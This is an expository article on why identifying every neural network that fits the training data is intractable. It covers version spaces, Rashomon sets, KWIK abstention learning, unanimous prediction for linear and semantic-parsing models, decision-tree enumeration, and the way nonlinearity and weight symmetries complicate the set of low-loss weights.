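# Why finding every neural network that fits the data is intractable, and what researchers do instead

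## Models that fit the data, and why one would want all of them

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. A large network has billions of them. The network takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, passes it through layers of simple arithmetic, and produces an output, such as the label "cat". Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs match a collection of examples with known answers. It ends at one setting of the weights, but usually many other settings would have matched the examples about as well, and some of them give different outputs on inputs that nobody has tried yet.

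The set of all settings that fit the data is easy to define, and researchers can compute it for some simple kinds of model. Nobody knows how to compute it for deep networks, and there are several kinds of obstacle.

### Eight points and a line

A small example illustrates most of the vocabulary. It comes, with coordinates added, from *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. The points (3,3), (3,4), (4,3) and (4,4) are labeled plus, and the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are labeled minus. The model is a straight line with weights a, b and c. It outputs plus at (x, y) if ax + by + c is above zero, and minus otherwise.

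The weights (1, 0, −2) put the boundary at the vertical line x = 2, (0, 1, −2) put it at the horizontal line y = 2, and (1, 1, −4) put it at a slanting line between the two groups. Each boundary classifies all eight points correctly. But at the new point (4, 1), the horizontal line gives minus and the other two give plus, and the eight examples don't determine which is correct.

Each full setting of the weights is a point in weight space, which here has three dimensions. A hypothesis is one candidate function from inputs to outputs. Different points in weight space can represent the same hypothesis, as (2, 2, −8) and (1, 1, −4) do by drawing the same line. The training loss measures how badly a model fits the examples. In this toy case, it can be the fraction of the eight training examples that the line gets wrong. Networks usually train on something smoother, such as the average squared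 error. A hypothesis is consistent if it reproduces every training example exactly, and the consistent hypotheses in a class make up its version space.

That last term goes back to Mitchell (1977). *Version Spaces* describes a method guaranteed to find every rule consistent with a set of positive and negative examples, and discusses it in connection with a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Storing the whole set is feasible when the rules can be ordered from specific to general, because it is enough to record where the set begins and ends in that order. For example, suppose each rule has the form "positive if the temperature is at least t". If 7 and 9 degrees are positive and 2 and 4 degrees are negative, every t above 4 and up to 7 is consistent, so we can describe infinitely many rules by storing only 4 and 7.

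A single mislabeled example can empty a version space, though. Suppose someone mislabels (0,0) as plus. The minus point (1,1) now lies on the segment between two plus points, so no straight line can separate the groups. The usual remedy is to tolerate some error. The low-loss set contains every weight setting whose training loss is at most some chosen number, and with a tolerance of one error in eight, it still includes all three lines above. Work on interpretable machine learning uses a similar set, called the Rashomon set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) defines it as all models whose loss is within ε of that of the best model in the class. The paper measures loss on held-out data instead of the training examples, so its Rashomon set can differ from the low-loss set.

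The posterior is a probability distribution over weights, so it can grade settings of the weights where a set can only include or exclude them. It is proportional to a prior distribution (how plausible each setting was before any data) times the probability of the observed labels under that setting. In the noise-free toy case, this means removing every setting that gets a point wrong from the prior and rescaling what remains. The output at (4,1) is then the probability of plus, which is the share of the remaining probability on lines that give plus there.

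At some new inputs, the infinitely many lines that fit the data are unanimous, meaning they all give the same label. At (5,5), for example, they all give plus. For any consistent line, ax + by + c is at most zero at (1,1) and above zero at (4,4). It changes at a constant rate along the diagonal, so it keeps rising and is still above zero at (5,5). Learning theorists call the remaining inputs, where at least two consistent hypotheses differ, the disagreement region.

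### How far apart equally good networks are

The choice among networks that fit equally well matters because they can give different outputs for the same input. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 copies of a small image network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The copies in a pool differed only in sources of randomness such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Average test accuracy stayed between 85.7 and 86.8 percent, with a spread of half a point or less within each pool. For up to about half of the test images, at least two of the near-best networks gave different labels.

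That is a strict measure, because an image counts if even one network in the pool disagrees, and networks that each get about 14 percent of the images wrong can easily get different ones wrong. On an easier collection of clothing pictures, the figure was typically below 20 percent. Still, an accuracy score would not have shown any of this disagreement.

Language models show something similar. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models that differed only in the random seed, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. All of them improved steadily through training, but between roughly step 256 and step 2,000 their predictions moved apart. The larger models' predictions later moved closer again, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the models finished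 further apart than at the start. Size seems to help, but these models are very small by present standards, so the trend is only weak evidence of how much disagreement survives in a large one.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) treats such disagreement as a defect and proposes ways to reduce it, because people affected by high-stakes decisions want those decisions to be consistent. One can also keep the disagreement and use it as a sign that the data do not determine the answer.

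### Answering where all agree, asking where they do not

In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues made this use of disagreement one of the eight topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from MIRI. They call it inductive ambiguity identification and introduce it with a parable they credit to Dreyfus and Dreyfus. The US army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does so well on so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They find that all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy one, and that the network has learned to sort pictures by brightness.

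The story is a parable, and the argument does not depend on whether it happened. Taylor and colleagues add a laboratory anecdote from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, in which a classifier told insects apart by the size of the bubbles in their microscope slides. "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" are both hypotheses consistent with every training example. A network that holds only one of them will label a sunny photograph of an American tank without any sign of a problem. A system that held both could detect that they give different labels for that photograph and request the correct label from a person. That one label would eliminate the wrong hypothesis.

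Having the whole set of models that fit the data lets a system answer only when they all agree and leave the other cases to a person. If the right model is in the set, any answer they all share must be correct.

### Learning that "knows what it knows"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) had already formalized this idea as KWIK learning. The learner has a class H of hypotheses, one of which is true. An adversary picks the inputs. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or abstain, and it sees the true label only when it abstains. If it gives one wrong answer, the whole run fails. The learner aims to keep the number of abstentions below a fixed bound.

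The KWIK model is interesting for safety because its guarantees hold even when an adversary chooses the inputs. Most guarantees in machine learning assume that new inputs resemble the old ones. As Taylor and colleagues point out, that assumption fails once the Soviets learn about the classifier and start disguising their tanks.

When H is finite and the labels contain no noise, a very simple procedure works, the enumeration algorithm:

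1. Begin with a list V of all the hypotheses in H.
2. For each new input x, compute the output of every hypothesis in V.
3. If the outputs are all the same, give that output as the answer.
4. If they differ, abstain, look at the true label, and delete from V every hypothesis that got x wrong.

The true hypothesis labels every input correctly, so it always stays in V. Any unanimous answer is therefore correct, and the learner makes no mistakes. The learner abstains only when hypotheses in V disagree. At most one of their outputs matches the true label, so each abstention removes at least one hypothesis from V. Since V starts with |H| hypotheses and always keeps at least one, the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times, whatever inputs the adversary chooses.

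Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there to prevent it. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who either of them is. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. One night Ann and Bob come in. The six pairs lead to different predictions, so the owner abstains, and a fight breaks out. Only two pairs are consistent with this, both with Cal as the peacemaker and either Ann or Bob as the instigator. The next night Ann and Cal come in. Both remaining pairs predict no fight, so the owner can answer with certainty without knowing who the instigator is. With 20 patrons there are 380 pairs, and each abstention rules out at least one, so the owner abstains at most 379 times, even though more than a million different groups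 of guests are possible.

The bound looks worse for larger classes. In one such class, each hypothesis labels exactly one string of n bits plus and every other string minus. A learner that may make mistakes can always guess minus and will be wrong once. Balsubramani (2015) explains in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that a KWIK learner can need 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions, because until a plus turns up it cannot be sure about any string it has not seen. Balsubramani also notes that storing the version space explicitly can take exponential memory, although for some classes the algorithm can run without storing it.

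Taylor and colleagues wrote that efficient KWIK algorithms were known only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite classes or low-dimensional linear ones. They listed neural networks as a direction for further research.

They also pointed to the assumption that the true hypothesis is in H, and this seems to me-free reasoning's weakest joint.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled. It should read: "They also pointed to the assumption that the true hypothesis is in H, which is the weakest joint in the argument."]

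A useful H has to be large enough to contain the truth but small enough that the surviving hypotheses agree on some unseen inputs. If H contained only rules about brightness, every surviving hypothesis could agree on an American tank in sunshine, and all of them would be wrong. Enlarging H makes it more likely to contain the truth, but it also shrinks the set of inputs on which the surviving hypotheses agree. If H contains every possible function, they differ on every unseen input, and the learner can only memorise labels one by one.

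Later theory has mostly relaxed the ban on mistakes. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum showed that allowing one mistake reduces the bound from |H| − 1 abstentions to about the square root of 2|H|. For a million hypotheses, the bound falls from 999,999 to roughly 1,400. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) handles many infinite classes, in a setting where an adversary inserts arbitrary inputs into an otherwise ordinary stream. If the adversary fixes those inputs in advance, wrong answers and needless abstentions can both grow more slowly than the length of the stream. This work makes progress on the number of abstentions but gives up the guarantee of zero errors, which Taylor and colleagues wanted because even one error could be highly undesirable in their setting.

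### Five things that "identifying the set" can mean

The enumeration algorithm lists every surviving hypothesis, but it uses the list only to check whether they agree on the next input. Listing the hypotheses and checking their agreement are different tasks, and "identifying the set" can mean at least five different tasks. The straight-line classifier shows how much their difficulty varies, even on a single set of separable data.

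| Task | What it asks for | Difficulty for a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one member | Any weight setting that fits | Easy |
| Checking a claim about all members | For example, whether every fitting setting gives plus at x | Easy |
| Measuring the set | The volume of weight space it fills | Exact answer very hard, good approximation feasible |
| Sampling from it fairly | Random members, with each region's chance proportional to its volume | Feasible to a good approximation |
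| Describing it completely | A usable description of every member | Easy: one inequality per example |

The first row is easy because each training example puts one linear inequality on the weights, and fast methods exist for solving systems of linear inequalities. The second row takes one more inequality. To check whether every fitting line gives plus at x, we add x to the data with the label minus and look for a line that fits. If none exists, the claim holds. The inequalities describe the set of fitting lines completely, but its volume is still hard to compute. As Sayedi and colleagues note, computing it exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle, while a randomised algorithm can approximate it in reasonable time.

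A fair sample also cannot settle a claim about all members. Suppose that one millionth of the set, by volume, gives minus at x and the rest gives plus. A thousand fair draws will miss the minus part about 99.9 percent of the time. Missing it hardly affects a weighted prediction, but it means that a sample with only plus answers cannot guarantee that every member gives plus.

Apicella and colleagues write that computing the exact Rashomon set of a neural network is "generally intractable". That is reasonable as a claim about describing the set completely, but it leaves open how hard the other four tasks are. They instead train a pool of 100 networks, which amounts to finding one member of the set a hundred times. They state that the pool captures only the models their training procedures can reach, so it is not a fair sample of the set.

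## Model classes whose fitting members can all be found

The enumeration algorithm for KWIK learning works through a finite list of hypotheses. An infinite class can't be listed this way, but we can sometimes still describe exactly which members fit. In the toy problem, a set of inequalities, one per example, described all the fitting lines. When a model's output is a number that depends linearly on its weights, the description is even simpler, and it also shows which new inputs the fitting models agree on.

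### The area of Ohio

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, worked on programs that turn questions into database queries. Their program answers only when all fitting models agree, a rule they call the unanimity principle. A small example has three training phrases, each paired with an unordered collection of database symbols:

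- "area of Iowa" gives area and IA
- "cities in Ohio" gives city and OH
- "cities in Iowa" gives city and IA

The examples don't state which word produces which symbol. The program then meets a new phrase, "area of Ohio".

In the model, each word contributes some number of copies of each symbol, and the output for a phrase is the sum of its words' contributions. The matrix S holds word counts, with one row per training phrase and one column per word. The matrix T holds the symbol counts for each phrase's target output. The weights form a matrix M, which holds the number of copies of each symbol that each word contributes. A model fits all the examples if SM = T.

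Suppose M₀ is one solution. For any other solution M, S(M − M₀) = T − T = 0, so every column of M − M₀ lies in the null space of S, the set of vectors that S sends to zero. Conversely, adding null-space vectors to the columns of M₀ leaves the product with S unchanged. The full set of solutions is therefore M₀ + BA, where the columns of B are a basis for the null space and A is any matrix of the right shape. With six words and three independent examples, the null space has three dimensions. There are four symbols, so A is a 3 × 4 matrix with twelve free entries, and M₀ and B describe infinitely many solutions.

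For a new input x, written as a row of word counts, the model outputs xM. All solutions agree on x exactly when x lies in the row space of S, meaning that x is a weighted sum αS of the training rows. If x = αS, then xM = αSM = αT, which is the same for every solution M. Conversely, if all solutions agree on x, then x(M₀ + BA) is the same for every A, so xB = 0. This means x is orthogonal to the null space of S, and every vector orthogonal to the null space lies in the row space.

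"Area of Ohio" passes this test because it equals "cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa" plus "area of Iowa". Combining the outputs for those three phrases in the same way leaves area and OH. Every solution therefore outputs area and OH, even though the solutions differ on whether "area" or "of" contributes the symbol area.

The single word "Ohio" fails. In one solution that fits all three phrases, "Ohio" contributes OH and city, "Iowa" contributes IA and city, "cities" contributes nothing, and "area" contributes one area and minus one city.

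### Why two solutions are enough

Minus one city makes no sense as a translation. Khani and colleagues start from a stricter class, in which every contribution is a non-negative whole number. Only four such mappings fit the three phrases, because area can come from either word of "area of" and city can come from either word of "cities in". All four translate "Ohio" as OH.

The stricter class is harder to search because finding a whole-number solution means solving an integer linear program. This type of problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Finding one solution also doesn't show whether the others give the same output. To check this for an input x, Khani and colleagues choose a random weighting v of the symbols and solve two integer programs, which find the largest and smallest values of xMv over all solutions. If the two values are equal, with probability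 1 every solution gives the same output at x.

They then allow fractions but still forbid negative numbers, which turns the problem into a linear program that computers can solve efficiently. The set of solutions grows, so the solutions may agree on fewer inputs. Any answer they all agree on is still correct, because the true mapping is still in the set. Allowing negative numbers as well gives the null-space description.

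With fractions allowed, the solution set is convex, so it contains the line segment between any two of its members. This allows a check that takes much less computation. During training, the method finds one solution M₁ in the interior of the set and draws a second, M₂, at random from a small ball around M₁ that lies inside the set. For each new input x, it compares xM₁ with xM₂ and answers only if they are equal.

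If two sampled solutions, M₁ and M₂, agree at x, then with probability 1 all of the infinitely many solutions agree there. The output changes linearly across the set of solutions, so if some solutions disagreed at x, those that match M₁ there would form a flat slice through the set, like a plane through a solid ball. A randomly drawn M₂ would have probability zero of landing on that slice. The same result holds for any finite number of test inputs together.

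The trick depends on numerical outputs. If a linear output varies at all across a convex set of models, almost any two of them will give different outputs, so comparing two is enough to reveal the disagreement. With labels, two models can agree while a third disagrees. In the toy problem, the vertical and slanting lines both label (4,1) plus, so comparing only those two would miss that the horizontal line labels it minus.

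### How well it worked, and what it assumed

Khani and colleagues tested the fully relaxed version, which allows negative contributions, on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography such as "what river runs through the most states". They trained the system on 600 of the questions, which took under 30 seconds, and tested it on the other 280. It recovered the right symbols for 70 percent of the test questions. For 84 percent of those, the symbols fitted together into a complete query in only one way, so the system recovered the full query for 59 percent of all test questions. None of the answers it gave were wrong. The best system of the time reached 91.1 percent precision and recall, but without a guarantee of correctness.

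The guarantee requires the true mapping to belong to the class, which is not quite the case for real questions. For example, "largest" means longest in "largest river" and biggest in "largest city", so no fixed translation of single words is correct. Khani and colleagues handled this case by using pairs of adjacent words, but they acknowledge that their assumptions are still wrong for real data. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the perfect score observed on GeoQuery. A system with a true error rate of 1 percent would also often make no errors in roughly 200 answers.

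Noise causes a separate problem because, if a model only has to fit approximately, every weight in most solutions can shift slightly. The solutions then no longer agree exactly on any input. Whole-number weights cannot shift slightly, so the integer version can tolerate a fixed number of errors in the training outputs. For GeoQuery, the researchers removed the training examples that a best-fitting mapping could not reproduce exactly.

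### Linear classifiers

If two weight settings satisfy all the inequalities for a linear classifier, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either one. The consistent weights therefore form a convex cone. In the toy problem, adding the weights of the vertical line, (1, 0, −2), to those of the horizontal line, (0, 1, −2), gives the weights of the slanting line, (1, 1, −4).

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) proves that no strategy guaranteed never to err can answer more often than the unanimity rule. For linear classifiers, the paper applies the rule to each input x by testing whether some classifier fits the data with x added as a positive example, and whether some classifier fits the data with x added as a negative one. If both exist, the learner abstains.

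The tests take little computation, but the learner may hardly ever be able to answer. Suppose that all inputs lie on a circle and every training label so far is minus. For any new point on the circle, one linear classifier cuts off that point alone and labels it plus, while another labels everything minus. Both fit the data, so the learner has to abstain on every new point, however many examples it has seen. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, for this reason, a learner using linear classifiers has no general guarantee of answering anything. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes the general condition, which is that the class has a finite star number. This means there is a limit to how many inputs can be singled out in this way, each by a hypothesis that differs from a common one on that input only. Without such a limit, a learner that is never wrong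 has no guarantee that its share of abstentions will shrink toward zero.

With less contrived inputs, drawn from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions in a fixed number of dimensions, El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound on the share of abstentions does shrink toward zero as the number of examples grows.

A learner can also gain certainty by assuming more about the class. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) considers the last stage of an image classifier, which receives each image as a point in space and gives every category a score. The paper assumes a limit on how fast the scores can change with distance. A category's margin is its score minus the highest score among the other categories. If "cat" has a margin of at least 2 at a labeled cat, and no margin changes by more than 1 per unit of distance, then the margin for "cat" stays positive at all points less than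 2 units away. Every permitted scoring function therefore predicts "cat" at those points, and this can be shown without listing or describing the functions. The guarantee covers only the last stage. It treats the earlier layers that turned images into points as fixed, and another network could arrange the images differently.

### Volume and fair samples

The cone of consistent weights extends to infinity, so measuring its volume requires bounding the weights, for example between −1 and 1. The bounded region is a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, proved that computing the volume of a polytope exactly is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, a sum with n! terms for an n-by-n matrix. This result is the source of the #P-hardness mentioned earlier.

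Randomness makes an approximation feasible. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan, in *A Random Polynomial Time Algorithm for Approximating the Volume of Convex Bodies*, start by stretching the body so that it is not too long and thin, and divide space into tiny cubes. They then run a random walk over the cubes:

1. Begin in a cube that meets the body.
2. With probability one half, stay put. Otherwise choose one of the 2n neighboring cubes at random.
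3. Move there if that cube also meets the body (slightly enlarged, for technical reasons), and stay put if it does not.
4. After enough steps, the walk is about equally likely to be in any of the cubes, so its position is a nearly fair sample.

Dyer and colleagues estimate a volume from such samples by using a chain of nested bodies that leads from a ball of known volume down to the target body. Each body fills at least a quarter of the one before. They estimate each of these ratios from samples, then multiply the ball's volume by all of them. Sampling only from the ball and counting the points that land in the target can fail in high dimensions, because the target may fill so little of the ball that no points land in it.

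The difficult part of their proof is showing that the walk spreads out in a reasonable number of steps. In a region shaped like two large rooms joined by a narrow corridor, a walk could stay in one room for a very long time. A convex body stretched into a reasonably round shape has no such corridor, because any surface that divides it into two large parts must itself be large.

The original algorithm was polynomial but too slow to be practical, requiring roughly d²³ convex programs in dimension d. The best bound for ordinary computers is now about d^3.5 + d³/ε² tests of whether a point is in the body, where ε is the relative error, according to *Improved Upper and Lower Bounds for Quantum Convex-Body Volume Estimation* (Zhang, 2026). At least about d² tests are necessary. For fair samples, *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) quotes about d^3.5 tests for the first point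 and d² for each later one. With a thousand weights, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, that is about 30 billion tests for the first sample and a million for each later one.

### Listing every good decision tree

A decision tree labels an input using a series of yes-or-no questions. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which gives the label. The number of trees of limited depth is finite but can be far too large to check them all. With 20 yes-or-no features and at most four questions before reaching a leaf, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees. Even finding the single best one is NP-hard.

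*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) finds every near-optimal tree for several real datasets. Its algorithm, TreeFARMS, scores a tree by its training error plus a penalty λ for each leaf, and keeps all trees that score within a chosen percentage of the best. It uses branch-and-bound, growing trees piece by piece and abandoning a partial tree as soon as no completion could score within that range.

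For example, suppose that the best score is 0.10, the tolerance is 10 percent and λ is 0.01. The threshold is then 0.11. Suppose also that a partial tree has four leaves, some of them final, and that the final leaves misclassify 8 percent of the training examples. The partial tree and every tree grown from it must score at least 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12, because further questions can only add leaves and can't undo errors in the final ones. The algorithm can therefore discard them all. A second bound also counts unavoidable errors, which occur when two examples have identical features but different labels, because any tree misclassifies at least one of them.

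TreeFARMS saves memory by grouping subtrees that have equal scores. If a question has 1,000 equally good subtrees on one side and 1,000 on the other, the algorithm can represent the million combinations without storing each one.

On a small benchmark called Monk2, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds. A method that samples trees from a posterior found 488 distinct trees, and methods that retrain on random subsets of the data found around 20,000. Most of these were not good enough to belong to the set. Xin and colleagues point out that without the full list, they would not have known how little the sampling methods found. The figure of 100 million somewhat exaggerates the variety, because two trees can apply the same tests in a different order and compute the same function.

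With the full list, researchers can check claims about all good models directly. In data on who would accept a coupon for a bar, Xin and colleagues found that how often people already went to bars was the most important information for every well-performing tree. Some lists are too long to store. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, a smaller leaf penalty and a 15 percent tolerance gave 10¹² trees. TreeFARMS can still draw fair samples from its compressed representation of such a list.

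*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduces SORTeD, an algorithm that produces the trees in order from best to worst. At each question, it pairs the best left subtree with the best right one, then considers replacing either with the next best. If the left subtrees score 0.10 and 0.40 and the right ones 0.10 and 0.32, the best pair scores 0.20, and the next best, which replaces the right subtree, scores 0.42. A user can stop at any point and still have the best trees. In tests on 30 datasets, SORTeD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and used about a tenth of the memory.

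PRAXIS, from Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, gives up the guarantee of completeness for more speed. Instead of a strict lower bound on what a partial tree could achieve, it uses the score of a good completion that a fast heuristic finds. If that score is over the threshold, PRAXIS abandons the partial tree, although a better completion might have qualified. Heile and colleagues compared run times and peak memory for trees up to depth five, with a limit of 90 hours and 200 gigabytes:

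| Dataset | Examples | Features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s, 3.7 GB | 7 s, 0.16 GB | 0.09 s, 0.13 GB |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 553 s, 28 GB | 683 s, 1.1 GB | 0.8 s, 0.29 GB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours, 22 GB | 35 s, 0.28 GB |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | did not finish | did not finish | 40 min, 22 GB |

SORTeD does not outperform TreeFARMS on every dataset, as the Diabetes row shows, but it handles large numbers of features much better. On every dataset where an exact method could compute the full set for comparison, PRAXIS recovered more than 98 percent of it on average, and often all of it. That is plenty for estimating which features matter, but it is weaker support for a guarantee that all the trees agree, since a missing tree could be the only one that disagrees. The share PRAXIS found for Higgs is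 unknown.

The hardness results concern the worst case, so these successes don't contradict them. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that solvers for mixed-integer linear problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware combined. Listing every tree that fits the data still becomes infeasible as trees get deeper and the number of features grows.

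The size of a class is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can find all its fitting members. Linearity meant that one solution and a null space could describe infinitely many translations, and convexity kept the random walk from getting trapped. The trees had neither property, but the class was finite, and a partial tree's errors limited how good any completion could be. Without such limits, a search would have had to check 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees one at a time.

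## What non-linearity does to the set of low-loss weights

The null-space description and the check with two random solutions both relied on outputs that change linearly with the weights. A neural network's outputs do not change linearly, because the network multiplies weights from successive layers together and contains units that switch on for some inputs and off for others. Two very small networks show these effects separately.

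### Two weights multiplied together

The network f(x) = abx multiplies its input by a weight b and then by a weight a. Suppose it has one training example, with input 1 and target 1, and the loss is the squared error, (ab − 1)². The weights that fit the example perfectly are those with ab = 1, which form a hyperbola with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative.

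The settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both lie on the positive branch. Their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), has a product of 1.5625 and a loss of about 0.32, so it is not a perfect fit and the set is not convex. The loss on a straight line between two perfect fits can be as large as we like. Halfway between (100, 0.01) and (0.01, 100), it is about 6.2 million. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss between perfect fits can also be arbitrarily large for a broad class of deep networks in which one can scale up one of the last two layers and scale down the other without changing the output.

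The two branches never meet, because going from a positive a to a negative one means passing through a = 0, where the loss is 1. The low-loss set therefore has two separate pieces for any tolerance below 1. With three weights and the condition abc = 1, there are four pieces, one for each combination of signs that gives a positive product. Zhao and colleagues show that a linear network with l layers has 2^(l−1) pieces if all its weight matrices are square and the data force them to be invertible.

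Adding one unit connects the two branches. In the network f(x) = (ab + cd)x, if a = b = cos θ and c = d = sin θ, then ab + cd = cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, so the fit is perfect for every θ. As θ goes from 0 to 180 degrees, (a, b) moves from (1, 1) on one branch to (−1, −1) on the other.

The awkward shape of the set of perfect fits comes entirely from how the weights represent the function, because every perfect fit computes the same function, f(x) = x. If we describe the network by the single number p = ab instead, the problem is linear again and has one solution.

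### One unit that switches on and off

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z). A hidden unit applies it to a weighted sum of its inputs, so the unit is on when the sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The smallest such network is f(x) = a·max(0, wx + b). Suppose it has to fit two data points, mapping 0 to 0 and 1 to 1.

We can't solve for the weights in one go, because the formula for the output depends on whether the unit is on. There are four cases:

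| On at x = 0? | On at x = 1? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The output at 1 is 0, so there is no fit |
| Yes | No | The output at 1 is 0, so there is no fit |
| Yes | Yes | b is positive and ab = 0, so a = 0 and the output at 1 is 0: no fit |
| No | Yes | A fit whenever b ≤ 0, w + b > 0 and a(w + b) = 1 |

In the last case w must be positive. The graph of f is flat up to a kink at t = −b/w and then rises in a straight line. The two inequalities put t in the range from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The line has to reach height 1 at x = 1, so its slope is 1/(1 − t), and every solution has the form

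f(x) = max(0, x − t) / (1 − t).

Unlike the first network's function, this network's function is not determined by the data. All solutions output 0 when x ≤ 0. At x = 0.5, their outputs range from 0 to 0.5, with the highest value at t = 0. At x = 2, the output is (2 − t)/(1 − t), which is 2 when t = 0, 11 when t = 0.9, and has no upper limit.

The check with two random solutions also stops working. Every solution with t at or above 0.5 outputs 0 at x = 0.5. If we draw two values of t uniformly, both fall in that range with probability 1/4. The two solutions then agree at x = 0.5, although infinitely many others give different outputs there.

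### How the cases multiply

An activation pattern records which units are on for each training input. One unit and two examples gave four patterns, and only one of them led to a fit. With m units and n examples, there are mn on-or-off entries, so there are at most 2^(mn) patterns.

Many of these patterns can't occur. If the input is a single number, a unit is on for inputs on one side of its kink and off for those on the other. For 20 examples, that leaves 40 patterns per unit instead of about a million. But ten such units still have 40¹⁰ combinations, or about 8 billion if we ignore the order of the units. Inputs with more dimensions allow more patterns. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023) quotes a bound on the number of patterns for a single unit, which is a power of the number of examples, with the dimension of the data as the exponent.

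Further layers add more units and make each case harder. In the first hidden layer, the condition for a unit to be on is a linear inequality in the weights, such as w + b > 0. In the second layer, the inputs are outputs of the first, so the condition contains products of weights from both layers and its boundary in weight space is curved. The equations for fitting the data contain products with one factor from each layer, even in a deep linear network, which has no switching. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, although the network can compute only the functions that a single layer can.

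A network with three hidden layers of 512 units each is tiny by current standards. When it is trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, the activation pattern for a single setting of its weights has about 92 million entries. A solution by cases, like the one above, would have to determine which patterns can occur and then solve a system of polynomial equations and inequalities for each.

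### Different weights, same function

Different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function, because the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. A layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such permutations for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a common image classifier.

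ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry. For any positive c, max(0, cz) equals c·max(0, z), so we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the function. With 100 hidden units, we can choose c separately for each one, so every setting of the weights belongs to a 100-dimensional family of settings that compute the same function.

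Many training procedures use weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which removes most of the freedom to rescale. On the hyperbola ab = 1, it leaves only (1, 1) and (−1, −1). It does not remove permutations, and as Mishkin and Pilanci note, a penalized network with one hidden layer of m units still has at least m! optimal settings. For the single ReLU unit above, weight decay also favors the solution with its kink at t = 0. But it favors that solution for its smaller weights, and the two examples give no reason to trust the solution's prediction at x = 2.

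Exact symmetries don't affect unanimity, because all the copies give the same answers. Researchers have tried to design networks without them, for example by fixing some weights at random constants so that no two units are interchangeable. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) shows that large families of nearly equivalent solutions can remain. The inputs to a layer often vary in only a few directions, so units with different fixed weights may still be able to compute the same functions on the data. For instance, a unit with no connection to one pixel may be able to recover that pixel's brightness from correlated pixels nearby.

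If a unit has two inputs that are always equal in the training data, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same output on every training example but different outputs when the inputs differ. The parable of the tanks has this structure, with the type of tank and the brightness of the picture as the two inputs. No symmetry of the architecture relates two such solutions, and treating them as duplicates would hide a difference that a cautious system needs to detect.

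### How many dimensions the perfect fits have

Fitting each training example exactly puts one equation on the weights, and each equation normally reduces the dimension of the set of solutions by one. Cooper (2018) proved a version of this in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* for networks with more weights than examples, one numerical output and a smooth activation function. Possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data, the weights that fit perfectly form a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of examples, unless no weights fit perfectly. If the network has several outputs, each example gives one equation per output.

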